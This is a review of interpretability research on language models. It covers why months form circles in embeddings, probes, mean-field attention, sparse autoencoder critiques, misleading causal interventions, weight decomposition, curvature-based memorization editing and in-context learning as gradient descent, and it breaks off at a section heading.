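If σ = 1, the association falls by a factor of about 2.7 over half a year, and the first three amplitudes are about 0.43, 0.22 and 0.15. The spread of the points is proportional to the square of the amplitude, so the once-a-year circle accounts for about 59% of the total, nearly four times as much as the twice-a-year wave, on which January and July coincide. A plot of the two widest directions therefore shows a circle. If σ were 0.1, the association would fade within about three weeks, the amplitudes would be 0.43, 0.38 and 0.33, and no single circle would dominate. The circle therefore appears because, in text, the association between two months depends on the gap between them and fades slowly as the gap grows.

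### How well the prediction fits

Karkada and colleagues built word embeddings from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia. They also recorded activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, on prompts such as "The month of the year is April". They estimated σ from the text and compared the predicted shape with both the embeddings and the activations. The months form a circle in both, and the theory roughly predicts the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves, but usually not their absolute size.

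May is the only month out of place in the word embeddings, because "may" is also a verb, and the researchers left it out when they computed the axes. Gemma does not have this problem because it can use the prompt to tell which meaning applies, while a fixed word vector is the same in every context. When the prompt makes the meaning clear, Gemma's representations of the months even become more circular from layer to layer. The theory explains why the circle appears in word embeddings, and the language model's representations have the same shape, but nobody has derived how a transformer's training produces it.

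Years do not repeat in a cycle, so their waves do not have to fit a whole number of times into the range. The theory therefore predicts an open curve, with the faster waves adding the ripples that earlier researchers had noticed. The curve in the Wikipedia embeddings has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles concern those years that the association between two years no longer depends only on the gap between them. The kinks are good evidence for the theory because they appear where this symmetry in the text fails. In Gemma, 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations simply because the model processes years digit by digit.

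### Removing the months' own co-occurrences

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends on how often months appear together. They set every month–month entry of the matrix M* to zero, as if months appeared together only as often as chance predicts, and computed new embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the inner products between their vectors came close to the month–month associations that the researchers had removed.

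The circle survives because many other words carry information about the season. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. The researchers model this by giving each word i a favourite time of year tᵢ. Its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) · (1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where g is highest at zero and falls off on both sides. Averaged over the year, the association between any two seasonal words depends only on how far apart their favourite times are. The symmetry of the months therefore extends to all seasonal words, and its eigenvalues grow in proportion to how many there are. The deleted block has only 144 entries, which is too few to disturb a pattern that hundreds of words share.

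The limited number of dimensions also matters, because an embedding with as many dimensions as words could reproduce the zeros exactly. A smaller one preserves the large patterns instead, and these return the months to their original positions. In a further test, ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

This makes the statistical explanation harder to rule out. If a researcher filters the obvious sentences out of a training set and still finds the circle, that doesn't show that the model worked out the calendar by some other means. It also makes "only statistics" less dismissive than it sounds, because the embedding recovers the time of year as a hidden variable behind thousands of word counts, and those counts have this form because activities such as skiing are seasonal.

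### Maps and timelines

The same theory explains why a linear probe can read dates and coordinates from a model's activations. If the activations contain waves of many frequencies, a weighted sum of them can approximate a straight line, as in a Fourier series, whose value at each point is the date or latitude. Higher-frequency waves add detail to the approximation. Halving the squared error takes roughly twice as many waves for a one-dimensional quantity such as time, and about four times as many for a map.

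Barenholtz tested how much of Gurnee and Tegmark's result simple word vectors can match, using the same 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures. Barenholtz represented each name as the average of fixed vectors for its words and used the same type of probe as the original study. R², the share of variation that a probe explains, was 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, compared with 0.87 and 0.78 for Llama-2-7B. Some of the words behind the signal are easy to interpret. Vectors for places further east are closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt", and vectors for western places are closer to those for the names of American universities.

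Averaging the vectors for the words in a name loses information, since "Paris" could be in France or Texas. Barenholtz therefore also used vectors trained on Wikipedia's links, with one fixed vector for each place or person. These reached an R² of about 0.79 for coordinates and 0.80 for year of death, compared with about 0.89 and 0.82 for Llama-2-7B on the same items. The comparison somewhat favours the fixed vectors, because each already corresponds to a specific place or person, while the language model has to infer which one is meant from the name.

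Llama-2 still locates places much more precisely, with a median error of 758 kilometres against 2,448 for the link-based vectors. Much of its advantage over simple word vectors comes from assigning places to the right country, which alone would give an R² of about 0.96. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was only 0.35 for Llama-2, compared with 0.06 for one set of simple word vectors. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probe's training, every representation located places there less accurately than guessing the continent's average position would. This fits the wave account, since a sum of waves that approximates a straight line in one region need not continue straight into the next. Llama-2 may have a better map than word statistics alone provide, but a successful probe is not enough to show that.

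### Hierarchies of concepts

Months and places vary continuously, but many concepts form a hierarchy, as an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. Nava and Wyart (2026) extend the theory to these concepts in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. They measure distance in WordNet, a hand-built database that links each noun to the more general nouns above it. The average M* score of two words falls roughly exponentially with the number of links between them. The fitted curve gives about 0.57 for a word and its parent, and 0.17 for two words with the same parent.

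Symmetry again determines the eigenvectors. Consider a small tree with "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and then "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish". Swapping the plant and animal branches leaves every distance unchanged, so one eigenvector gives plants positive numbers and animals the matching negative ones. Others separate flowers from trees and birds from fish. The broad split has a larger eigenvalue because it involves more words. With the fitted curve, the eigenvalue is about 2.7 for plants against animals and 1.8 for flowers against trees. The directions along which the embeddings vary most should therefore separate broad categories, and directions with less variation should separate the categories within them.

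Nava and Wyart tested this on 11,735 nouns, each with a single clear meaning. For each of 21 starting words, they sampled up to 5,000 trees of 15 words, in which every word above the bottom row has exactly two directly below it. For each tree, they compared the predicted eigenvectors with those of Wikipedia word embeddings and of Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors, which the model uses to score each possible next token. Both matched the prediction better than shuffled vectors did, whether the shuffling was across the whole vocabulary or only within a tree. With seven-word trees, the match still beat the stricter shuffle for most of the 144 possible starting words.

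The match was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma and of a small Llama model. The theory should fit best in the unembedding vectors, because they are the part of a language model that most resembles a word embedding. The weaker match in the middle layers suggests that word statistics explain less of a model's intermediate computation.

The result also offers another explanation for a pattern that Kiho Park and colleagues attributed to its usefulness. They had argued that a model should represent "bird" as the direction for "animal" plus a refinement at right angles to it, because the model could then change a bird into a fish without affecting whether it is an animal. They found this pattern in Gemma. Nava and Wyart found nearly the same right angles in artificial embeddings built only from their fitted curve. They conclude that the organization "may be useful for function, but is not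 driven by it". The claim that function does not drive it is too strong. Their experiment shows that function is not needed to explain the pattern, but function and word statistics could both contribute to it in a language model.

### Average attention, and what it leaves out

Fixed word vectors don't show how a model transforms its representations from layer to layer. Adler, Byers and Crovella study this in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (September 2026) by asking what an attention head does on average. An attention layer contains several heads, each of which assigns weights to the earlier tokens, takes a vector from each, and adds the weighted sum of those vectors to the current position.

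For every pair of tokens s and t, they measure Pₛₜ, the average attention that s pays to t across a large body of text. This table is the head's mean field. They also define cₜ as the average representation of token t at a given layer, and v(cₜ) as the vector the head would take from it. The head's average contribution to token s is then approximately

ẑₛ = Σₜ Pₛₜ v(cₜ).

The calculation starts from the model's input embeddings. At each layer, it adds up these contributions, applies the layer's MLP, and passes the result to the next layer, until the last layer. It doesn't require running the model on any further text.

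They did this for the 1,000 most frequent tokens, which make up about two thirds of ordinary text, and compared the predicted averages with the real ones using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The similarity, averaged over the layers, was 0.91 for GPT-2, 0.83 for Gemma 2 and 0.82 for Qwen-3-14B, a model from Alibaba. The method did worse on two Llama models, mainly because applying the MLP to an average is a poor approximation in those models.

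Measuring the mean field requires running the trained model, so it depends on more than the text. Adler and colleagues therefore tried replacing the attention table with plain co-occurrence counts. Similarity fell to 0.83 for GPT-2 and 0.72 for Gemma 2. Passing each token through the network by itself gives 0.80 and 0.69, so raw counts recover only about a third of what average attention adds in GPT-2 and about a quarter in Gemma 2. Counts did far worse in Qwen, but a numerical instability distorts that figure. Word statistics do influence how representations develop, but most of what average attention contributes depends on what the model has learned to attend to.

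A second version of the mean field applies to a single text. It takes the text's tokens, ignores their order, and predicts what each head would contribute if it behaved as it does on average. The researchers substituted this prediction for the real attention output at frequent tokens in three Pythia models, a family of open models with saved copies from throughout training. For roughly the first 100 training steps, the substitution barely worsened the models' predictions, although the models were improving rapidly. Attention was therefore not yet doing anything useful that depended on word order. The effect of the substitution began to grow after step 128 and grew sharply as induction heads formed, around steps 1,000 to 2,000. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. The timing was the same in models with 160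 million and 12 billion weights.

In a fully trained model, the difference between a head's output and this prediction indicates computation specific to the text at hand. Adler and colleagues measured this difference as one minus the cosine similarity. In GPT-2 it averaged 0.46 on prompts that repeat a random sequence, 0.37 on prompts that teach a task through a few examples, and 0.29 on ordinary text. Replacing attention with the mean field made the correct token almost 10,000 times less probable on the repeated sequences, but only about ten times less on ordinary text.

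The measure can help locate parts of a model worth studying, but it doesn't identify what they do. In GPT-2 it was also 0.29 on random tokens, where there is nothing to learn from the context, so the same score can mean very different things. The heads with the highest scores include induction heads, but also several that only carry information about a token's position. A head involved in planning should also depart from its average behaviour, so this method could help find it, but other tests would be needed to show that it was involved in planning.

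### How far word sequences predict the output

Statistics of word sequences also predict much of what language models write. An n-gram is a sequence of n words, and an n-gram model predicts the next word by counting what followed the previous n − 1 words in its training text. In the opening example of the carrot and the rabbit, a five-word window at the end of the second line would not contain "carrot", but a measure of topic could still favour "rabbit".

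In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) used a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words to predict the log-probability that a language model gives it. They tested this on more than 1,400 saved copies of models with up to 12 billion weights, using sentences absent from the training data. Early in training, when models rely most on word frequency, these three quantities explained 86 to 98% of the variation in log-probability. That share later fell, most in the largest models, but never below half.

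The outputs of larger models match the statistics of short sequences less closely. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) reports that the correlation between Pythia models' outputs and 5-gram scores falls from 0.57 with 70 million weights to 0.44 with 2.8 billion.

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, allowed more flexible rules, which could skip some of the preceding tokens or treat them as wildcards. For each prediction, he picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's. The chosen rule agreed with the model's top choice 79% of the time on simple children's stories and 68% on Wikipedia. Because he chose each rule after seeing the model's answer, these figures describe the predictions but don't explain them, a distinction Nguyen also makes. He leaves open how a model comes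 to follow one rule rather than another.

None of these figures measures how much of a model's computation consists of n-grams. Good predictions of English must correlate with n-gram counts because English text itself correlates with them. Even a model that planned every sentence in advance would usually write "of" after "in front". The part of a model's predictions that n-grams don't explain probably matters more for the question of planning. Michaelov and colleagues note that the largest models start to outperform smaller ones on standard benchmarks in the same phase of training in which simple statistics' ability to explain their predictions falls the most.

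### Where a structure comes from and what it does

A model may still use a structure that word statistics explain. A circle of months is convenient for calendar arithmetic, since adding five months is a rotation. Engels and colleagues gave causal evidence that language models use their circles of days and months. Karkada and colleagues agree that models exploit such geometry, and cite a case in which a model uses a curved representation to decide where to break a line of text. Word statistics could cause the circle to form during training, and later layers could then learn to compute with it.

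But a model can also have a circular representation without using it for arithmetic. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model represents the months in a circle, but it does not add by moving around it. It treats August as 8, computes 8 + 6 = 14 with the same mechanism it uses for other sums, and then converts 14 to February. That mechanism is periodic, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers rather than a twelve-month year. Researchers therefore have to intervene on the activations to find out whether a model computes with a representation, because neither its shape nor its origin in word counts shows this.

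## Testing whether the model uses a structure found inside it

The circle of months that Llama does not use for arithmetic is one case of a general problem. In a 2025 post, Apollo Research argued that methods that study each layer's activations in isolation, such as sparse autoencoders, are likely to find features of the activations rather than features of the model. These methods look for a compact description of the activations, but understanding the model requires features that make its computation simple, with few links between features in one layer and the next. The post gives four examples in which these two aims lead to different features.

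### Four cases that activations cannot settle

Suppose a network receives two numbers, x and y, that always lie on a complicated curve in the data, but the network treats them as unrelated. The curve will still be visible in the activations, because activations are transformed inputs. Another network could have the same activations in its early layers and use the curve in later ones, so a researcher who looks only at the early layers can't tell the two networks apart. Real text contains far more statistical relationships than any network could learn to use, which suggests that unused structure is common.

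Even if the network uses a curve, a sparse autoencoder may divide it differently than the network does. For example, a dictionary of 500 features can approximate a curve in a ten-dimensional activation space well by giving each feature a tiny segment. The network itself might use only 100 directions, which distinguish points coarsely along most of the curve and very finely along the few stretches that are crucial to what later layers compute. Sparse autoencoders do split curves into segments in GPT-2 small, where they represent a token's position in the text with a set of features that each cover a small part of the range.

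The third example has four objects: a blue square, a red square, a blue circle and a red circle. Later layers read colour and shape separately, so the model's features are "blue", "red", "square" and "circle", and each object activates two of them. A sparse autoencoder can achieve greater sparsity by learning one feature for each object, because then only one is active at a time. A different network might treat the four objects as separate cases and have identical activations. Sparsity doesn't always favour combinations. If three features from each of two groups are active at once, listing them separately takes six active features and listing the pairs takes nine. In either case, the sparser description may not be the one the later layers use.

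In the last example, a layer of ten neurons approximates x². Each neuron computes ReLU(ax + b), which is zero on one side of a point and a sloped line on the other, and the output weights combine the ten results into a weighted sum that approximates x². Only the direction in the ten-dimensional activation space that corresponds to this sum matters. The other nine are by-products of the calculation, and you can't tell from the activations alone which direction is the important one.

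If there were only one function, a researcher could read that direction from the output weights. Apollo Research therefore also describes a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 such functions, each spread over ten neurons. The functions have to share neurons, so their directions overlap. A dictionary trained on these activations would probably contain many by-products. These could look meaningful because each would tend to be active on inputs related to one function.

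### Replies to the argument

Several commenters thought that researchers could fix these problems by intervening. If changing a feature changes the output in the expected way, the model presumably uses that feature. According to the reply, this gives some evidence, but a researcher would need to know what the right change in the output looks like. A successful intervention does not show that the researcher has found the right direction, because changing a direction that lies close to one of the model's own features will also affect the output.

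Another suggestion was to weight features by their effect on the output while building the dictionary. The authors replied that this concedes their main point, because it uses information about later computation. They also doubted that existing methods of this kind handle all four examples. For instance, if a layer only rotates the plane containing the unused curve from the first example, a transcoder can still describe the layer's input and output in terms of segments of the curve.

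One commenter questioned whether the exact division into features matters, since someone who has features for "red square" and "red circle" can work out everything the model does with "red". The authors replied that individual neurons also contain all the information, with no reconstruction error, yet hardly anyone regards a list of neuron values as an explanation.

Which side is right depends on the purpose. A monitor that only has to detect red objects can work with either set of features. Someone looking for a search process has to know how features interact, and the wrong set could make one simple comparison between two options look like hundreds of unrelated rules. The paper has "may be doomed" in its title because its authors agreed that their examples are not conclusive.

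### Baselines for probes and dictionaries

Before asking whether a model uses a structure, a researcher can check whether training put it there. Probing research had to address this question early, because a sufficiently flexible probe can learn a task by itself, using the activations only to tell words apart. Barez and colleagues recount that this research flourished between 2016 and 2019 and catalogued many kinds of information present in activations.

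John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure this. Suppose a probe reads parts of speech. For the control task, the researcher assigns every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always get tag 3 and "ran" always tag 17. The network cannot have learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorized them. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity:

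selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

If a probe scores 95% on real parts of speech and 90% on random tags, we learn little about the network from its high accuracy. Hewitt and Liang found that the gap between these two scores tended to be much larger for linear probes than for multi-layer probes with similar accuracy on the real task.

For sparse autoencoders, the corresponding control is a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on several randomized versions of each. One was the model before training. Another had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and a third was the same except that it kept the trained token embeddings.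 As a negative control, they also ran the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of each token's embedding, so the same token got a different vector each time it appeared.

The researchers trained each autoencoder on 100 million tokens and let it use 32 features at a time. They sampled 100 features from each one and had a 70-billion-weight Llama model describe them from the texts that activated them. They then gave the Llama model texts with some tokens highlighted, and it had to judge from the description whether those tokens activated the feature. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a true case ranks above a false one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement.

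For the largest model, the curves for the trained network and the randomized ones overlap, while the negative control stays near 0.5. The randomized versions did worse than the trained ones in the smallest models, and earlier work on one-layer transformers also found a clear gap. A likely reason for the overlap is that language is already sparse, since any particular word is absent from most sentences. A random network preserves much of this sparsity, and a feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe.

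Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how many distinct tokens activate a feature. In the trained model, features respond to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while in the randomized networks they keep responding to one or a few. This difference is a better sign of learned computation than the description score, though a feature can respond to many tokens without being useful.

Another baseline leaves the network unchanged and randomizes the dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions in which part of the dictionary stays frozen at random values. On tests that use five features to detect a concept, the frozen versions did only 3 to 8% worse. A version that allowed small adjustments to the random directions reconstructed activations about as well as a fully trained autoencoder. So good scores on these tests can't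 show that the dictionary has found the model's own features.

To count as learned, a structure should at least be clearer in the trained network than in a randomized one with weights of the same size. For planning, the test is stricter if the randomized network keeps the trained embeddings, because word embeddings already contain much of the geometry that word statistics produce. If the structure also appears in that network, the later layers did not have to learn anything to create it. A probe should also perform better than one trained on random labels and better than the same probe applied to the raw input. But a structure that passes all these tests could still be a by-product, like the nine extra directions in the x² example.

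### How interventions mislead

Interventions can expose such by-products, but they assume that the altered activations resemble ones the model could have produced itself.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily this assumption fails in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Imagine that a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius r, and a researcher combines the horizontal coordinate of the point at the far right edge with the vertical coordinate of the point at the top. Each coordinate occurs naturally, but the combined point lies r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues found that three common methods all move activations away from their natural distribution: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping learned directions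 between inputs.

An unnatural state is harmless if later layers do not respond to the change that produced it. For example, if the next layer multiplies the state h by a matrix W, adding a vector v for which Wv = 0 does not affect the result, because W(h + v) = Wh. But an unnatural state can also activate a pathway that natural inputs never activate.

Grant and colleagues construct a small example with four activations and three hidden units. The network answers "A" if any hidden unit is active. Natural inputs of class A activate either the first unit or the second. The third unit computes

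max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

and is zero on every natural input. One class-B input has the activations (0, 0, 1, 0). Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The first two units remain silent, but the third now has the value 0.5, and the network answers "A". The intervention appears to confirm that the network uses this direction to recognize class A. In fact it worked through a unit that plays no part in recognizing natural examples of A.

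An altered state can also cause changes that a researcher doesn't notice. In an extended version of the example, the same intervention gives "A" in some contexts. In others it gives a third answer, "C", which those contexts would never have produced without the intervention. A researcher who tested only the first kind of context would miss the change to "C".

Makelov and colleagues had already shown in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that patching a chosen set of directions can have the intended effect by activating a dormant pathway. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) objects that their definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. To settle how serious the problem was, researchers needed to know which successful interventions had worked for the wrong reason.

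In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted extra pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion weights. A planted unit becomes active only when a certain combination of activations exceeds the highest value that combination reaches on any test prompt. The models therefore behave as before on these prompts, and researchers can switch the pathways off to see which interventions depended on them. The tasks included continuing phrases such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she", and choosing between "is" and "are".

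The results are worst for distributed alignment search, a method that uses gradient descent to find the direction along which swapping values between two prompts most reliably swaps the answers. On the pronoun task, planted pathways of the kinds that show up as unusual activity in single neurons accounted for most of the effect in 81 to 100% of the successful swaps. The search optimized only for changing the answer, and a planted shortcut was easier to use than the model's own mechanism. On the task of choosing between "is" and "are", the figures were much lower in GPT-2, at most 7%, but 38 to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

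One safeguard is to keep the altered activations close to natural ones. Grant and colleagues did this with a penalty that reduced the divergence in a 7-billion-weight model without losing accuracy. But Liu and Chen found that distance from natural activations is a poor way to detect misleading interventions. On the pronoun task, two standard measures of this distance identified the misleading successes with an AUROC of only 0.21 to 0.46, worse than guessing. Misleading interventions were often closer to natural activations than sound ones, perhaps because a small change is enough to activate a planted pathway.

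Checking what happens after the intervention worked better. This test reruns the model while holding every later neuron within the range it has on natural inputs that lead to the same answer. If the model then loses much of its preference for that answer, the intervention's effect depended on unnatural activity. The test's AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 for pathways visible in single neurons. It fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models when each neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

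In the original models, the test flagged at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions. It flagged about 30% of successes on the "is" or "are" task in Qwen when the researchers forced the search to avoid the most obvious directions. The low rate for standard interventions is reassuring about ordinary patching, but only for misleading successes that are visible in single neurons. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80 to 94% of those and at most 2.6% of the rest.

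An intervention can also show no effect even when the model uses the feature being tested. Stefan Heimersheim, then at Apollo Research, pushed GPT-2's activations in random directions and found that the output barely changed until he had rotated them by about 40 degrees. When he started from artificial random activations instead, the output began to change immediately. Trained networks may correct small errors, so the effect of a small edit to a real feature could disappear before it reaches the output. A larger edit is more likely to have an effect, but also more likely to create activations the model would not normally produce. Heimersheim hoped that sensitivity to small pushes would identify a model's real features without relying on a dataset, but he later concluded that a poor baseline might explain much of his evidence.

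A good intervention uses values that occur naturally, tests more than one strength and context, and compares the result with that of a similar change in an unrelated direction. Choosing the direction for an independent reason, such as a probe's result, is better than searching for one that has the desired effect.

### Starting from the weights

In its post, Apollo Research suggested that researchers decompose the weights themselves. The weights contain the whole computation, so no part of them should correspond to a pattern that comes only from the data, such as a curve in the inputs that the network does not use.

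*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduces the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition. It treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and splits this vector into components. The components should be faithful (they add up to the original weights), minimal (the network needs as few as possible for any one input) and simple. In training, the method estimates how much each component matters for an input, runs the network with only the most important ones, and adjusts the components so that the output matches the original network's.

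This method takes a lot of compute, since every component is as large as the network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) presents a version that takes less compute and breaks up each weight matrix separately. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that this version also learns how important each piece is, instead of always keeping a fixed number.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a complete, though small, language model. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices, which they call subcomponents:

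W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ.

The vector V_c determines which activations a subcomponent responds to, and U_c determines what it adds to the result. A separate network estimates the importance g of each subcomponent at each position in the text, from 0 to 1. The method multiplies the subcomponent by a number m between g and 1 and requires the output to stay nearly the same. If g = 1, m must be 1, which leaves the subcomponent unchanged. If g = 0, m can be anything from 0, which removes the subcomponent, to 1.

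The requirement applies to every combination of these numbers, which makes it much stricter than a test that removes all the unimportant pieces at once. Suppose two subcomponents have opposite effects on the output that cancel out. Removing both changes nothing, so the weaker test would count both as unused. The stricter test counts both as important, because removing only one changes the output. Since nobody can try every combination, the method tries random ones and uses gradient ascent to search for the most damaging one. This adversarial search is the main difference from the 2025 version.

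The model had four layers and 67 million weights. Bushnaq and colleagues allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 did anything, and an average of 205 were important at any one position. The number in use hardly changed when they varied the number available from half to four times the original. With transcoders, by contrast, larger dictionaries produced more features. The number of subcomponents in use therefore seems to depend on the model rather than on the capacity the researchers allowed, which is encouraging given the example with 500 features and 100 directions.

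The reconstruction is still rough. Using only the subcomponents with any importance raised the model's average prediction error from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition also withstood only a limited adversarial search. The difference between the altered and original predictions (their KL divergence) was 0.83 after 20 steps but 25.3 after 160, so some supposedly unimportant subcomponents matter in the worst combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues think complete robustness would not be desirable, but they have not established how much is enough.

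Decomposing weights does not entirely remove the original worry, because the result might partly reflect the decomposition's training objective. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) avoids this problem by studying models trained with most of their weights at zero. Researchers can interpret the remaining weights one by one, without a learned decomposition. This works only for models trained this way, because individual weights in ordinary dense models usually do not correspond to recognizable functions.

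### Separating memorization from shared computation

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) also start from the weights in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They have a less ambitious aim, but apply their method to a model about a hundred times larger. They measure curvature, or how sharply a model's error rises when its weights move in a particular direction, to separate weights used for many inputs from weights used for only a few.

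Earlier work had linked memorization to high curvature, because a small change to the right weights can ruin a model's recall of a passage it has memorized exactly. Merullo and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they averaged over many texts. Each memorized passage is sensitive to a different direction, so each direction matters for very few texts and is nearly flat on average. A mechanism that many texts share keeps its curvature, because all of them are sensitive to the same direction.

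Calculating the curvature exactly is impossible for a large model, so they use an approximation called K-FAC. For each weight matrix, they record the activations a that enter it and the error gradients g that come back to it, over about 20 million tokens. They then compute two averages,

A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ].

Let vⱼ be an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μⱼ, and uᵢ an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λᵢ. Each pair gives a direction uᵢvⱼᵀ in weight space, with an approximate curvature of λᵢμⱼ. The curvature is high if the inputs often vary along vⱼ and the error is sensitive to changes along uᵢ. The weight matrix is a sum of these directions in different amounts. The researchers keep the amounts for the directions with the highest curvature and set the others to zero.

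They tested this on OLMo-2, a family of language models with public training data. In the 7-billion-weight model, they edited MLP weights in three layers and kept enough directions to account for 60% of the total curvature. Before the edit, the model could complete 99.9% of a set of memorized training passages word for word, but afterwards only 3.4%. On famous historical quotations, which the researchers had not used to choose the edit, the figure fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The edit also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, from 19.0 to 22.8. A version with 1 billion weights gave similar results, with recall of the training passages falling from 98.5% to 2.8%.

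The results are less favorable when the curvature edit is compared with singular value decomposition, a simpler method that sorts the directions in a weight matrix by size and doesn't measure curvature. Removing small directions with this method cut the larger model's recall to 3.0% on the training passages and 17.5% on the quotations, with slightly lower perplexity. Curvature had a clearer advantage on the quotations in the smaller model, where it cut recall to 27.7%, compared with 39.6% for singular value decomposition. It also had a clearer advantage in an image classifier that the researchers had trained with wrong labels on a tenth of its images. After the curvature edit, the classifier gave the memorized wrong label for 3.5% of those mislabeled images, down from 81.6%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

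The edit's effect on other abilities is more relevant to what kind of computation the model runs. After the edit, the 7-billion-weight model kept 95 to 106% of its original accuracy on tests of logical reasoning and 93 to 99% on questions where the prompt contained the answer. It kept 74 to 86% on questions that required it to recall facts, and 66 to 74% on mathematics. Recall fell most for rare facts. Accuracy on naming the chief executives of companies fell by 78%, while accuracy on common facts, such as the largest city in a country, barely changed.

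In one arithmetic problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original until the last step, where it added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. It still knew how to solve the problem but could no longer do the sum. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized arithmetic results, or that precise calculation may need specialized directions that the model uses for few other texts. They don't choose between these explanations.

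Curvature measures how widely the model uses a direction in its weights, so low curvature can't serve as a test for memorization, or high curvature as a test for search. An algorithm for a rare kind of problem would have low curvature, and a simple grammatical rule that applies in every sentence would have high curvature. If a network planned only when it wrote poetry, an edit that removed its memorized quotations might also remove its ability to plan.

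### Use without search

The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed contains a structure that does well on most of these tests. Two subcomponents in its second layer interact to direct attention to the last few tokens. Both come directly from the model's weights. Their interaction is strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. Removing one of them sharply reduces attention to recent tokens, while removing other subcomponents of the same matrix barely changes it. The model learned this structure and uses it at nearly every position in a text, but the structure only directs attention to recent tokens.

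The same tests could show that a chess network uses a representation of a future move or that a language model uses a representation of a rhyme. Neither result would show that the network compares alternatives or that the rest of its computation would adapt to a different goal.

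## In-context learning: memorized tasks or a learning algorithm

In-context learning means learning a task from examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. If a prompt lists "sea → mer" and "dog → chien" and then gives "house →", a language model will usually continue with "maison". It may have recognized the task as translation into French, relying on a summary of its training data. It may also have worked out a rule from the examples, using a learning procedure that runs inside the network and could also handle tasks the training data never contained.

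It is hard to tell whether a model trained on ordinary language has memorized tasks or learned a learning algorithm, because nobody can list the tasks in the training text. Researchers therefore train small transformers on artificial tasks, most commonly linear regression. Each prompt lists some inputs with their outputs, and the model has to predict the output for a new input.

### Gradient descent in an attention layer

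Suppose the outputs follow a linear rule, y = w·x, and w is unknown. A standard way to learn w is to start with a guess and reduce the squared error on the examples,

L(w) = ½ Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)².

One step of gradient descent with step size η changes w by

Δw = −η Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ.

If w starts at zero, it becomes η Σ yᵢxᵢ, and the prediction for a new input x is

η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x).

An attention layer can compute the same sum. It gives each example a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, and gives the new input a query q. The inner product of the query with each key determines how much of that example's value the layer adds. Standard attention first applies a softmax, which turns the inner products into positive weights that sum to one. Linear attention omits the softmax, so its output is Σ vᵢ (kᵢ·q). If the keys are the inputs xᵢ, the query is x and the values are ηyᵢ, this output equals the prediction after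 one step of gradient descent. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives explicit weights for such a layer, including for starting guesses other than zero.

Take the examples (1,0) → 2 and (0,1) → −1, the query (1,1), and a step size of one. Gradient descent moves w from (0,0) to 2·(1,0) − 1·(0,1) = (2,−1), which predicts 2 − 1 = 1. The attention layer never forms w. The query's inner product with each example input is 1, so the layer adds 2 × 1 and −1 × 1 and also gets 1. (The 2022 paper averages the error over the examples instead of summing it, so it would need a step size of two here.)

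One step is enough here only because the two inputs are at right angles and have length one. Suppose the second example were (1,1) → 1, which fits the same rule. One step would then give w = (3,1) and predict 4 for the input (1,1), although the correct answer, 1, is in the prompt. Several smaller steps would correct this, and a transformer can perform one in each layer.

### What small transformers learn

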